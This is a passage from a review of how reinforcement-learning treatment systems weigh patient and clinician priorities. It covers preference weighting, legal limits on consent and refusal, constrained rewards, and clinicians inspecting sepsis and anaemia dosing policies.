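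Clinicians' past decisions are another possible substitute. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017) argues that asking patients is difficult without a high-quality questionnaire, and treats each clinician's decision as a noisy sign of what the patient wanted. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to the patient's goals instead of the clinician's. In one simulation by Kosorok and colleagues, with 100 patients, the best possible value was 1.90. The method reached 1.88 when clinicians chose the right treatment 80% of the time. When they were right 60% of the time, it reached 1.75, slightly below the 1.77 from optimising only the more important outcome. The method therefore works well if clinicians already know what their patients want and usually act on it, but patients need it least in that case.

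### When patients and clinicians disagree

The methods so far give the clinician no vote on the weights. Templin and colleagues model open disagreement between the two sides. Their system, PiPrO, predicts a single outcome, such as whether a patient will take a medicine as prescribed, from two descriptions of the same case. A language model writes one description from the community's point of view and one from the physician's. The same small neural network scores both, and a mixing weight $\alpha$ combines the scores:

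$$\text{score} = \alpha\,s_{\text{community}} + (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{physician}}$$

The program learns $\alpha$ by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreeing with feedback from the community and physicians. Everything is simulated, including the 10,000 cases and both kinds of feedback. The community comments on every case, but a set share of its answers are flipped at random. Physicians comment on only some cases, and in a set share of their answers they say the patient will take the medicine, whether or not that is true.

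As community feedback became noisier, $\alpha$ moved towards the physicians, and as physician feedback became more biased, it moved towards the community. When both got worse, it stayed near 0.5. Templin and colleagues see this as a sensible response to the relative reliability of the two sides. However, the predictions were most accurate with $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, while the learned value tended towards 0 or 1 when only one side was unreliable. It climbed close to 1 even in a run with no noise or bias.

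The reward helps to explain these extremes, because $\alpha$ weights each side's agreement as well as its score. If the predictions match the community 90% of the time and physicians 80% of the time, the reward is $0.9\alpha + 0.8(1-\alpha)$, which is highest at $\alpha = 1$. Apart from a mild penalty for extreme values, the system gets the most reward by giving all the weight to whichever group its predictions already match more often.

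"Reliability" here means agreement with one true outcome, which makes sense for a factual question such as whether a patient will take a drug. It makes much less sense for the cholesterol drugs, where Templin and colleagues say that neither patients nor providers are wrong. If a patient minds injections and the doctor does not, no later observation will show that either was wrong. A single $\alpha$ for all cases also cannot give the patient more say about injections and the doctor more say about the risk of liver damage.

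It is still reasonable to take reliability into account, because treating confused answers as exact would serve the patient badly. A program needs a fallback when a patient's wishes are unclear, but it need not be the doctor's priorities. In the item-response methods, unclear answers move a patient's reward weight towards the average of other patients, while in PiPrO, noisy community feedback moves the weight towards physicians. People who are in pain, tired or answering in a second language tend to give less consistent answers, so under PiPrO's rule they would lose influence over their own treatment because of their illness or the wording of the form. A hospital could instead ask them again in a different way.

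Other researchers treat disagreement as a negotiation. Templin and colleagues describe a 2025 system, from a group led by a different Chen from the one in the colon cancer study, in which one program represents the doctor and another the patient. Each program has its own priorities among goals such as efficacy, cost and side effects. The two take turns making offers, and reinforcement learning improves their bargaining strategies. Related systems use rules that make each side concede more as time passes. The aim is to maximise the two sides' combined satisfaction or to balance it between them.

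This keeps both sets of priorities visible until the end, but the result depends on what counts as a good agreement. Suppose the doctor has Ana's weight and the patient has Ben's, and plan C (76% survival, burden 0.5) is also available:

| Plan | Doctor's score ($w$ = 0.05) | Patient's score ($w$ = 0.3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.765 | 0.590 | 1.355 |
| B | 0.730 | 0.680 | 1.410 |
| C | 0.735 | 0.610 | 1.345 |

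Maximising the sum selects plan B. A rule that requires both sides to do better than their worst option selects plan C, because plan A is the patient's worst and plan B is the doctor's. Compared with plan B, plan C scores 0.070 points lower for the patient and 0.005 higher for the doctor. This compromise looks balanced only if both have an equal stake, but it is the patient who will live with the burden. A patient in pain may also concede sooner just to start treatment.

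Doctors usually know more than patients about what a treatment will do. In the formulas of Butler's group and its successors, that knowledge belongs in the estimates of $F$ and $S$, which can be checked against data. Suppose a doctor corrected plan A's survival to 78%, lowering the switching point to 0.08. Ana's weight of 0.05 would still be below it, so she should still have plan A. A doctor's expertise can change her treatment by changing the estimates, without replacing her weight with the doctor's.

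## Ethical and legal limits on what may be traded

Every score so far allows a large enough gain on one outcome to offset a loss on another. With a weight of 0.3 on burden, Ben would accept the heaviest burden on the scale for a little over 30 extra percentage points of survival. But if he has refused a ventilator outright, ventilating him would be unacceptable however much it improved his chance of survival, and in many countries it would be unlawful. Some limits of this kind protect the patient's own choices, while others come from lawmakers, regulators and insurers.

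### When a ranking brings back paternalism

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. Paternalism is "soft" when the person's information or capacity to decide is reduced, and "hard" when the person is competent and informed. In recent decades, medicine has moved towards shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes values.

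McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that software could reverse this. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer returning. Watson was not a reinforcement learning system, but its ranking measure played the same role as a reward. McDougall objected that the measure applied the same value to everyone, although some people with terminal cancer prefer palliative care to more chemotherapy. She also worried that doctors and patients would treat the top option as the right answer without noticing that it involved a value judgement. She called for *value-flexible* systems, in which the patient's own values determine the ranking from the start. The questionnaire methods in the previous section are attempts to do this.

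Diagnostic software can hide a value judgement in a threshold. Suppose a program estimates the chance of cancer from a scan and recommends a biopsy only when that chance is above 70%. If a needless biopsy does harm $f$ and a missed cancer does harm $m$, a biopsy is the better choice when the chance of cancer is above $f/(f+m)$. A threshold of 70% is therefore correct only if a needless biopsy is 2.3 times as bad as a missed cancer, and few patients would agree that it is. A program that displayed the probability would leave that comparison to the patient and the doctor.

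Doctors can be paternalistic too, but a hospital has many doctors and may have only one AI system. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and put them to 25 physicians and 12 language models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and the median model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models' answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians than on the others.

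Each physician answered only once, so the study by Chandak and colleagues cannot show that a model is more rigid than an individual doctor. They also estimated how much weight each model gave to patient autonomy, benefit to the patient, justice and avoiding harm, and most models' weights fell within the physicians' range. They are concerned about scale, because a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities may be able to find another doctor, but a hospital that relies on a single model applies the same priorities to every patient.

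Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, doubt that value-flexible software is enough. In their example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor's software maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and it recommends palliative care.

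Alice's goal of being alive on a certain date is hard to capture in quality-adjusted months. In an invented example, palliative care would give her four months at a quality of 0.8, or 3.2 quality-adjusted months, and chemotherapy would give her seven months at 0.4, or 2.8. Giving quality less weight would switch the recommendation to chemotherapy, but it could equally favour a treatment that kept her alive for five and a half months, which would not be long enough to reach the date. She needs a reward for being alive on that date, which a standard questionnaire would be unlikely to cover. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a questionnaire long enough to catch every such goal would be impractical, while a short one would miss some people's values.

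Telling Alice what the software maximises doesn't let her judge whether a recommendation fits her priorities. Even a program that maximised length of life might recommend palliative care, if it predicted that she could not survive six months on chemotherapy. One proposal is therefore that each recommendation come with reasons she can check against her priorities.

### Whether clinicians can correct for the system's values

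Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied to McDougall that Watson only gave advice and that the clinician and patient still made the decision, so nobody had handed the value judgement to a machine. He added that doctors pressured patients long before computers did, and that software trained on enough data could account for individual values better than an overworked oncologist. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that she saw both opportunities and risks in such systems. The two therefore disagree less about what the software could become than about how a ranked list affects a patient, since McDougall holds that a patient who first sees the options in ranked order is already reacting to someone else's priorities.

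The line between advice and decision is also less sharp than the reply suggests. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela acknowledge in *Ethics of medical AI* (2020) that Watson supported the decision partly by producing its own ranked answers. In principle, Watson's influence could range from very slight to full control.

Whether a clinician can correct for the system's values depends a good deal on what the screen shows. If it shows only "plan A", Ben's doctor may suspect that the recommendation doesn't suit him but has no way to check. If it shows the survival and burden of both plans, the doctor can quickly work out that plan B is better for him. Di Nucci warns that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. His concern is a good reason to keep the estimated outcomes separate from the weights. It doesn't support ranking plans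 by survival alone, which isn't purely medical either because it gives burden no weight.

Clinicians may also find it hard to depart from a recommendation. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* names three difficulties: judging whether the system's output is adequate, fitting it into a shared decision with the patient, and deciding for or against it in an institution that has adopted the system.

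The early evidence on Watson did not address any of this. In one study that Di Nucci and colleagues discuss, its recommendations agreed with experts in 96% of lung, 93% of rectal and 81% of colon cancer cases. Agreement meant that the experts' choice appeared in the green or amber group. These figures measure how often the software matched oncologists, but both could have been wrong about what a patient wanted.

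Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose a better measure, *value-congruence*, which is how well the chosen treatment fits what the patient cares about. They borrow it from research on patient decision aids. A trial could test directly whether clinicians correct for the values built into the software by comparing value-congruence in clinics that use it and clinics that don't.

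### Consent and refusal

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The case concerned Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her about the 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

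A doctor who uses software that scores only survival still has this duty. If plan B is a reasonable alternative, Ben's doctor must tell him about it even when the program ranks it last. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that professional medical opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. If doctors came to treat a program's shortlist as normal practice, its reward could gradually narrow the range of treatments patients have a right to hear about.

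*Montgomery* does not address whether patients must know that software was involved. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) examines four arguments for telling them, based on safety risks, moral rights, autonomy, and whether the information is material to the patient's decision. The materiality argument seems stronger for disclosing the software's goal than for disclosing that it was used. Ben may not care which program his doctor consulted, but he would probably care that it ignored burden. On American law, Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* cites Cohen's view that a duty to disclose is likely to be especially strong where the physician lacks good grounds for believing the recommendation. It adds that telling patients about a tool does not lower the standard of accuracy the tool must meet.

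The law on refusal is firmer. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), the High Court in England held that a hospital had acted unlawfully by continuing to ventilate a paralysed woman who had the capacity to refuse and wanted the ventilator switched off. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults in England and Wales can also refuse treatment in advance. This protects patients who are later sedated, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed.

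Patients can refuse a treatment, which removes it from the list of actions a program can choose from, but they do not have an equal right to demand one. In *Burke* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that doctors need not provide treatment they consider clinically inappropriate, so a patient's request does not add an action to the list.

### Data protection, AI and device law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include explicit consent. The article normally doesn't cover a recommendation that a doctor considers and can reject. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose doctors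 accept nearly every recommendation could face a similar argument, though the case concerned loans and whether it applies to treatment advice is unsettled.

Where Article 22 applies, people also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a complex formula does not meet this requirement. Giving Ben the reward function would therefore not be enough. Someone would also have to explain how it led to his recommendation.

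The EU's AI Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most software that recommends treatments does. Article 13 requires developers to give hospitals information about the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

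Annex IV is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to regulating the reward. It requires the technical documentation to state what the system is "designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. Developers prepare this documentation for regulators, and the Act does not require them to show it to clinicians or patients. The Act separately requires telling people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage but not treatment recommendations in general. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

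In the United States, the legal limits depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals if it does not analyse medical images or signals and if professionals can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. Under Food and Drug Administration guidance revised in January 2026, software for time-critical decisions does not qualify because clinicians would not have time for this review. A sepsis dosing system would therefore probably be a regulated device. So would a program that advised patients directly, since the exemption covers only software for professionals.

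None of these rules specifies which outcomes a treatment reward must include, how much survival it may trade for another goal, or whether patients must be able to see or change the weights. The rules also don't establish who is accountable for a bad choice of reward. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) lists legal accountability for such systems among the field's unsolved problems.

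### Four ways to write a limit into a program

Suppose a hospital wants to keep treatment burden at or below 0.4, and the program's reward is survival alone. The designer could write the limit in several ways, each leading to a different treatment. Plan A again gives 80% survival with a burden of 0.7, plan B 74% with 0.2, and plan C 76% with 0.5.

| Form of the limit | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
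| Penalty | Subtract 0.05 if burden is above 0.4 | Plan A for everyone |
| Forbidden action | Remove every plan with a burden above 0.4 | Plan B for everyone |
| Constraint on expected cost | Keep the average burden at or below 0.4 | Plan A for 40%, plan B for 60% |
| Priority order | Keep plans within five points of the best survival, then choose the lowest burden | Plan C for everyone |

With the penalty, plan A scores 0.75 and plan B scores 0.74, so the program chooses plan A even though it exceeds the limit. A penalty above 0.06 would prevent this here, but not for a patient who had more survival to gain. The expected penalty is also smaller when a treatment might not break the limit, so a treatment with a one-in-ten chance of breaking it has an expected penalty of only a tenth of the full amount.

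**Forbidden actions.** Removing an action, often called *action masking*, means that no gain can outweigh the limit. The Dutch ventilator study described earlier did this when it allowed its policy to change each setting by only one level at a time. For a refusal of treatment, the mask has to be part of the training as well as the final choice:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

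$\mathcal{A}(s')$ is the set of treatments still allowed in the next state. Suppose a patient has refused ventilation. A hypothetical drug X gives 90% survival with a ventilator available as backup and 60% without one, while drug Y gives 75% either way. A program trained without the refusal values X at 0.90 and chooses it. If the hospital blocks the ventilator only when the patient needs it, the patient's chance of survival on X is only 60%. A program trained with ventilation excluded from $\mathcal{A}(s')$ values X at 0.60 and chooses Y.

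**Constraints on expected cost.** A *constrained Markov decision process* separates the reward from a cost and puts a cap, $d$, on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi \; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

$V_r$ is the policy's expected total reward and $V_c$ its expected total cost. Programs often solve this problem through its Lagrangian, which charges for going over the cap:

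$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The program finds the best policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the burden is above the cap and lowers it if the burden is below. For any fixed $\lambda$, the objective is the weighted sum with $w = \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, everyone gets plan A and the burden is 0.7, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.12, everyone gets plan B and the burden is 0.2, so $\lambda$ falls again.

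At exactly 0.12 the two plans tie, and the cap determines how many patients get each. If a share $p$ gets plan A, the average burden is $0.7p + 0.2(1-p)$, which reaches the cap of 0.4 when $p$ is 0.4. Average survival is then 76.4%, compared with 74% if everyone had plan B. A developer who deployed the last policy from training could give everyone the same plan instead of this mixture.

The average stays within the cap, but 40% of patients have a burden of 0.7, nearly twice the cap. If the patients' records are identical, chance decides who bears this burden, and some of them may be like Ben. Whether the average meets the cap also depends on the estimates. If plan A's true burden were 0.8, the average would be 0.44 and exceed the cap.

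A separate cap for each patient would rule out plan A, but a cap on expected burden would still allow a treatment with an equal chance of a burden of 0 or 0.8. To prevent that, the designer has to limit the probability of a heavy burden, for example to 5%. Average caps make more sense for shared resources such as beds, because what one patient doesn't use can go to another.

**Priority orders.** In a strict order with survival first, the program compares burden only when two plans tie on survival. A plan with 80.1% survival and the heaviest possible burden would beat plan A. Allowing a loss of up to five percentage points in survival avoids this and selects plan C, the moderate plan that no weighted sum would choose. With a tolerance of six points or more, the program selects plan B, so setting the tolerance is still a value judgement.

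### Penalties and forbidden actions in a Medicaid programme

*Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) applied both penalties and forbidden actions to care outside the hospital. (The lead author is not the Basu of the insulin study.) The data covered 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Care teams were helping them with medical and social problems. At each step the policy chose one of nine options, such as mental health support, food assistance or watchful waiting.

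The reward subtracted points for emergency visits and hospital stays and added points when the patient avoided them. It also added points when the patient's predicted risk fell and when the chosen help matched the patient's main type of need. Penalties discouraged unsafe choices, and a mask removed options that broke clinical rules or were inappropriate for the patient's condition.

Basu and colleagues estimated that 46% of patients would have had an acute event under the policy, compared with 58% under the care teams' decisions. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 2.2 to 21.8 percentage points. The recommendations changed a great deal:

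| Type of help | Care teams | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Managing chronic conditions | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

A quarter of the policy's recommendations were for support that the care teams had almost never given. The positivity assumption nearly fails here, which means that much of the estimated benefit depends on a model's extrapolation about what such support would do. A second method gave a similar estimate, 11.2 points compared with the original 12, but the doubt remains because that method also assumes that the records contain every important confounder.

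Basu and colleagues say the fall in mental health support does not mean the policy gives it less weight. In their review of 200 cases where the policy and the care teams differed, the policy often identified substance use problems behind anxiety or depression. This may be right for those patients. They also report from the review that the policy accounted for how housing and food affect illness, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp falls in housing and food assistance.

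The reward is another possible explanation. Its main component counts emergency visits and hospital stays, so help that eases a person's depression without changing either would add little to the reward. The mask could not prevent this, since masks only remove options. To protect mental health support, someone would have to write a minimum into the program, such as an offer of support within a month for everyone with depression.

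### Limits set for groups and for payers

Basu and colleagues also checked whether the policy worked equally well for different groups. Their measure, the *equalised odds discrepancy*, is the largest difference between groups in true positive rates or false positive rates, and they considered up to 5% acceptable. The policy's discrepancy was 3.8% for gender, compared with 5.3% for the care teams, and 5.6% for race and ethnicity, compared with 8.9%. They present both as improvements, but the figure for race and ethnicity still exceeds their limit. The estimate for smaller groups is also very uncertain. Only 1% of the people in the study were Asian, which would be about three of the 318 in the test set.

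The researchers chose both the measure and the 5% limit, and a different choice could conflict with what patients want. In an invented example, 70% of patients in one group are like Ana and choose plan A, while 70% in another are like Ben and choose plan B. If everyone gets the plan they prefer, survival is 78.2% in the first group and 75.8% in the second. A rule limiting this survival gap to one percentage point would force some patients to take a plan they did not want.

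Such a gap still deserves investigation, because people may refuse a treatment after bad experiences with hospitals or because nobody explained it well. Limiting only the gap is also risky, because a program can meet the limit by giving the better-off group worse care. A minimum standard for each group avoids that.

Payers can set limits too. Suppose plan A costs $30,000 more than plan B and improves survival by six percentage points. If the reward subtracts 0.01 for every $5,000, the extra cost exactly cancels the survival advantage, which values saving one life at $500,000. An insurer could avoid stating a price by capping average extra spending at $12,000 per patient, in which case 40% would get plan A. The Lagrange multiplier on the cap would still imply the same price, but people would see it only if they looked for it.

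US law bars Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a threshold based on quality-adjusted life-years when deciding what to cover. Congress was concerned about measures that value a life less because of a disability. Lawmakers rarely rule out a particular unit for scoring treatments, but this ban does not bind private developers who write reward functions.

A payer's priorities can also affect a recommendation when the medical facts stay the same. Harvard DBMI's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) recounts a case that Isaac Kohane presented, in which changing only the frame of reference altered the AI's judgement about the same patient. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposed label called "Values In the Model", which would report how a system decides in test cases that involve value judgements. It could show, for example, that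 a model's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. For a reward that includes cost, the label could also list the price of a percentage point of survival ($5,000 in the example above), so that a doctor could tell when cost had determined the recommendation.

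## Clinicians testing and revising the reward

A doctor may have no idea whether it is reasonable for a reward to subtract 0.125 for each point on the SOFA score. But the same doctor will probably object at once if a program recommends restarting vasopressors in a patient who is recovering well. Researchers can use such objections to find out what is wrong with a system and revise it.

### The revision loop

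The process has five steps:

1. Researchers train a policy on past records, using a first version of the reward.
2. They look for surprising results, such as a dose that clinicians hardly ever gave, or a predicted recovery for a patient who died.
3. They simulate what would have happened to those patients under the policy, and show clinicians the simulated course next to the real one and the medical notes.
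4. Clinicians point out what is implausible, and the team traces each fault to the reward, the data or the model of how patients respond.
5. The team changes the faulty part and trains again.

The fourth step is the hardest, because different faults can look the same. A policy may recommend too much of a drug because the reward ignores side effects, or because a few patients happened to do well on a high dose. Only the first is a fault in the reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* further distinguishes a reward that omits something the designer cared about from one that the program exploits.

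The experiments with question-asking models showed that a good average score cannot replace this review. Murphy and Saenz suggest checking before training whether one fixed action for everyone would do nearly as well as the best possible policy. If so, the program has little to learn from gathering information.

Clinicians also cannot review every possible reward. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez narrow the choice to rewards whose policies don't perform too differently from past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from existing records. This saves reviewers time, but it could also exclude a good reward that calls for a real change in practice.

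### Trajectory inspection in sepsis

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the AI Clinician, which they rebuilt from its published code using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. The rebuilt model's transition probabilities let them simulate a patient's course under the learned policy for up to 20 four-hour steps.

They chose cases in two ways. In the first, they found states where clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time, and picked one where the recommendation was much more aggressive than usual care. In the second, they ran five simulations for each patient and looked for starting states where the predicted outcomes were much better than the real ones.

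The first patient had just had heart bypass surgery and was recovering well. Doctors had largely stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and a scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. For patients in her state, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, which could have worsened the fluid in her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor.

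The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, and he died. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, although the policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors, which could not treat the tumour. Three of the simulated stays ended within 12 hours.

Ji and colleagues then checked the whole dataset for three faults that these cases suggested.

The AI Clinician's model is biased towards discharge. Many patients were still in intensive care when the 20 steps ran out, so the code moved them straight to "survived" or "died" to give them the final reward. Because the patient states do not include the step number, the model cannot learn that these artificial endings happen only at step 20. Suppose 100 patients remain in the same state for all 20 steps. Each has one ending in 20 steps, so the model learns a 5% chance of ending at every step. It then predicts that about 40 of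 them will leave within ten steps, although none did.

Ji and colleagues confirmed the bias by simulating the clinicians' own treatment, which also produced stays that were too short. To correct this, the designers would need to change how they assign the reward to patients with incomplete records, or add the step number to the state. Changing the size of the reward would not correct it.

**The model recommended high vasopressor doses based on few patients.** Among recorded cases in the first patient's state, six received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. With the most common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. The model therefore compared 100% survival with 92%. But if both treatments gave 92% survival, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

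The problem was widespread. In the 100 states where clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment least often, they had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

A different reward could have hidden this fault. On the ±100 scale, the first patient's recommended treatment appeared to be worth 100 points and the usual treatment about 84, so a vasopressor penalty of more than 16 points would have reversed the choice. The recommendation would have looked sensible, but the survival estimate would still have rested on six patients. The same penalty would have discouraged vasopressors for patients in shock who needed them.

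In the simulations, patients often appeared to be discharged while still on vasopressors. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before they leave intensive care. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of simulated stays had a vasopressor dose recorded in the final block, compared with 4.9% of real ones. Ji and colleagues suggest two causes. The system records the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who came off the drug early in the block still appears to be on it. The artificial endings also make patients who are still receiving treatment look as if they have been discharged. These causes probably do not explain the whole gap, since adding the survivors with artificial endings raises the real figure only to about 5.8%. The policy's frequent use of vasopressors presumably contributes too.

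A reward could require patients to be off vasopressors for several hours before a discharge counts as a success. This rule would be clinically reasonable, but it would not correct the model's predictions. In the simulations of the first patient, blood pressure barely changed in the step after a vasopressor dose, although these drugs work within half an hour. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that grouping records into fixed time blocks is still common and may be a reason policies perform differently in practice.

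A better reward alone would therefore have fixed none of the three faults. Ji and colleagues do raise one possible problem with the reward itself. The second patient eventually moved to comfort care, while the program was still maximising survival. But he, his family and his doctors made that decision 12 days after the part of his stay used in the study, so survival may still have been the aim then. A program could adapt to such a change in goal only if the record showed when it happened.

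Ji and colleagues stopped after the fourth step and did not correct the faults and retrain the policy, so they could not show that the corrections would work. They also chose cases by looking for disagreement with clinicians or with real outcomes, which is a poor way to find bad practices that the policy has copied from clinicians.

### Using known drug effects to correct Q-values

Experts can also intervene while the program is learning. Gaweda, Muezzinoglu and colleagues (2005) did this for anaemia in patients with kidney failure in *Incorporating prior knowledge into Q-learning for drug delivery individualization*. Clinics treat this anaemia with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The right dose varies considerably between patients.

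Muezzinoglu (2006), in *Approximate dynamic programming for anemia management*, gives the details. The target was a haemoglobin level of 11.5 g/dL, and the program chose doses from 0 to 60,000 units in steps of 5,000. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the Q-value of the dose it has just tried. The expert rule uses the fact that a smaller dose will not raise haemoglobin more than a larger one:

$$\text{if } x_{t+1} \le x_t < 11.5, \quad Q(x_t,a) \leftarrow Q(x_t,a) + \delta_t \quad \text{for every dose } a \le a_t$$

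Here $x$ is the haemoglobin level, $a_t$ is the dose given, and $\delta_t$ is the usual Q-learning correction, which would normally be negative after such a result. For example, if haemoglobin is too low and does not rise after 30,000 units, the program also lowers the Q-values of the six smaller doses. A matching rule lowers the Q-values of larger doses when haemoglobin is too high and does not fall.

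Muezzinoglu tested the rule on 100 simulated patients who responded normally to EPO and 100 who responded poorly:

| Method | Normal: haemoglobin | Normal: total EPO (thousand units) | Poor: haemoglobin | Poor: total EPO (thousand units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.21 | 286 | 11.44 | 468 |
| With the expert rule | 11.77 | 228 | 11.46 | 470 |
| The clinic's protocol | 11.75 | 223 | 11.56 | 475 |

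The rule brought normal responders back into the target range of 11 to 12 with about 20% less EPO, although the ranges for EPO use overlapped. It barely changed the average for poor responders, the group Muezzinoglu had expected to need it most, but he reports that their haemoglobin was outside the target range less often.

The rule relies on knowledge of the drug, but what counts as "too low" depends on the target, which can change. In *Individualized anemia management in a dialysis facility*, Gaweda, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) describe a later dosing system used at a Louisville dialysis centre. They first counted haemoglobin between 10 and 12 as success, then changed the range to 9 to 11 during follow-up. A steady level of 10.5 falls within both ranges, but the 2006 rule would class the dose as inadequate. The later system used model predictive control, which chooses a dose by predicting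 the patient's response. In *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, a randomised pilot trial of a similar approach, patients reached the target more often than under standard care.

### Handing some cases to the clinician

Another option is to let the clinician's judgement replace the program's for certain patients. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, did this for sepsis, using the SOFA score:

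$$Q = \begin{cases} Q^{\text{clin}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{clin}}) & \text{if SOFA} < 5 \\ Q(s_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q^{\text{clin}}$ is the estimated value of the treatment the clinician gave, assuming that the clinician also made the later decisions. Yazzourh and colleagues say the system relies on the clinician when a patient is critically ill, but the formula uses $Q^{\text{clin}}$ in mild cases. Wu and colleagues chose mild cases because, in an earlier study, patients with mild sepsis survived more often when their treatment was closer to the clinicians' policy. The pattern did not appear in severe cases, where the best treatment is less clear.

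The reward was 0.6 points for each point the SOFA score fell, plus 24 at the end if the patient survived to 90 days or minus 24 if the patient died. Estimated survival was 83.26% under clinicians, 97.49% under the program without the clinicians' Q-values, and 97.81% with them. Adding the Q-values therefore raised estimated survival by only 0.32 percentage points, or five or six patients in a test set of about 1,700. On a second database, it raised estimated survival from 94.62% to 95.83%.

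The overall estimate is hard to believe, since it would mean that changing only fluids and vasopressors could prevent about seven in eight deaths. Wu and colleagues converted the policy's expected reward into a survival rate using the relationship between the two in past records, so any error in the estimated reward also affects the survival estimate.

The formula uses only recorded decisions during training, so no doctor takes over a live case in this study. A hospital that wanted a real handover would also need a better threshold, because the SOFA score rises with the vasopressor dose. Starting a high dose could by itself raise a patient's score from 3 to 6 and hand the case to the program.

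### Testing a new treatment against standard care

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, let the program depart from standard care only when the data support the change strongly enough. They start from the hypothesis that the new treatment is no better:

$$H_0: \quad Q(s,a_{\text{new}}) \le Q(s,a_{\text{standard}})$$

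The program generates many models of how patients might respond, each consistent with the records. It uses half of them to choose the most promising treatment and the other half to test it. The probability of $H_0$ is the share of test models in which the new treatment is no better than standard care. The program recommends the new treatment if this probability is below a chosen level $\alpha$, and otherwise keeps to standard care. For example, if the new treatment is no better in 20 of 250 test models, the probability is 8%, so the program would switch at $\alpha = 0.10$ but not at $\alpha = 0.05$.

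This kind of test would have caught the vasopressor fault that Ji and colleagues found. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) had already advised readers to ask how big the "big data" in a study really was. Suppose six out of six patients survived on the rare treatment and 148 out of 161 on the usual one. If we treat every survival rate as equally likely before seeing the data, the probability that the rare treatment is no better is about 54%, so the program would keep the usual treatment at any reasonable $\alpha$.

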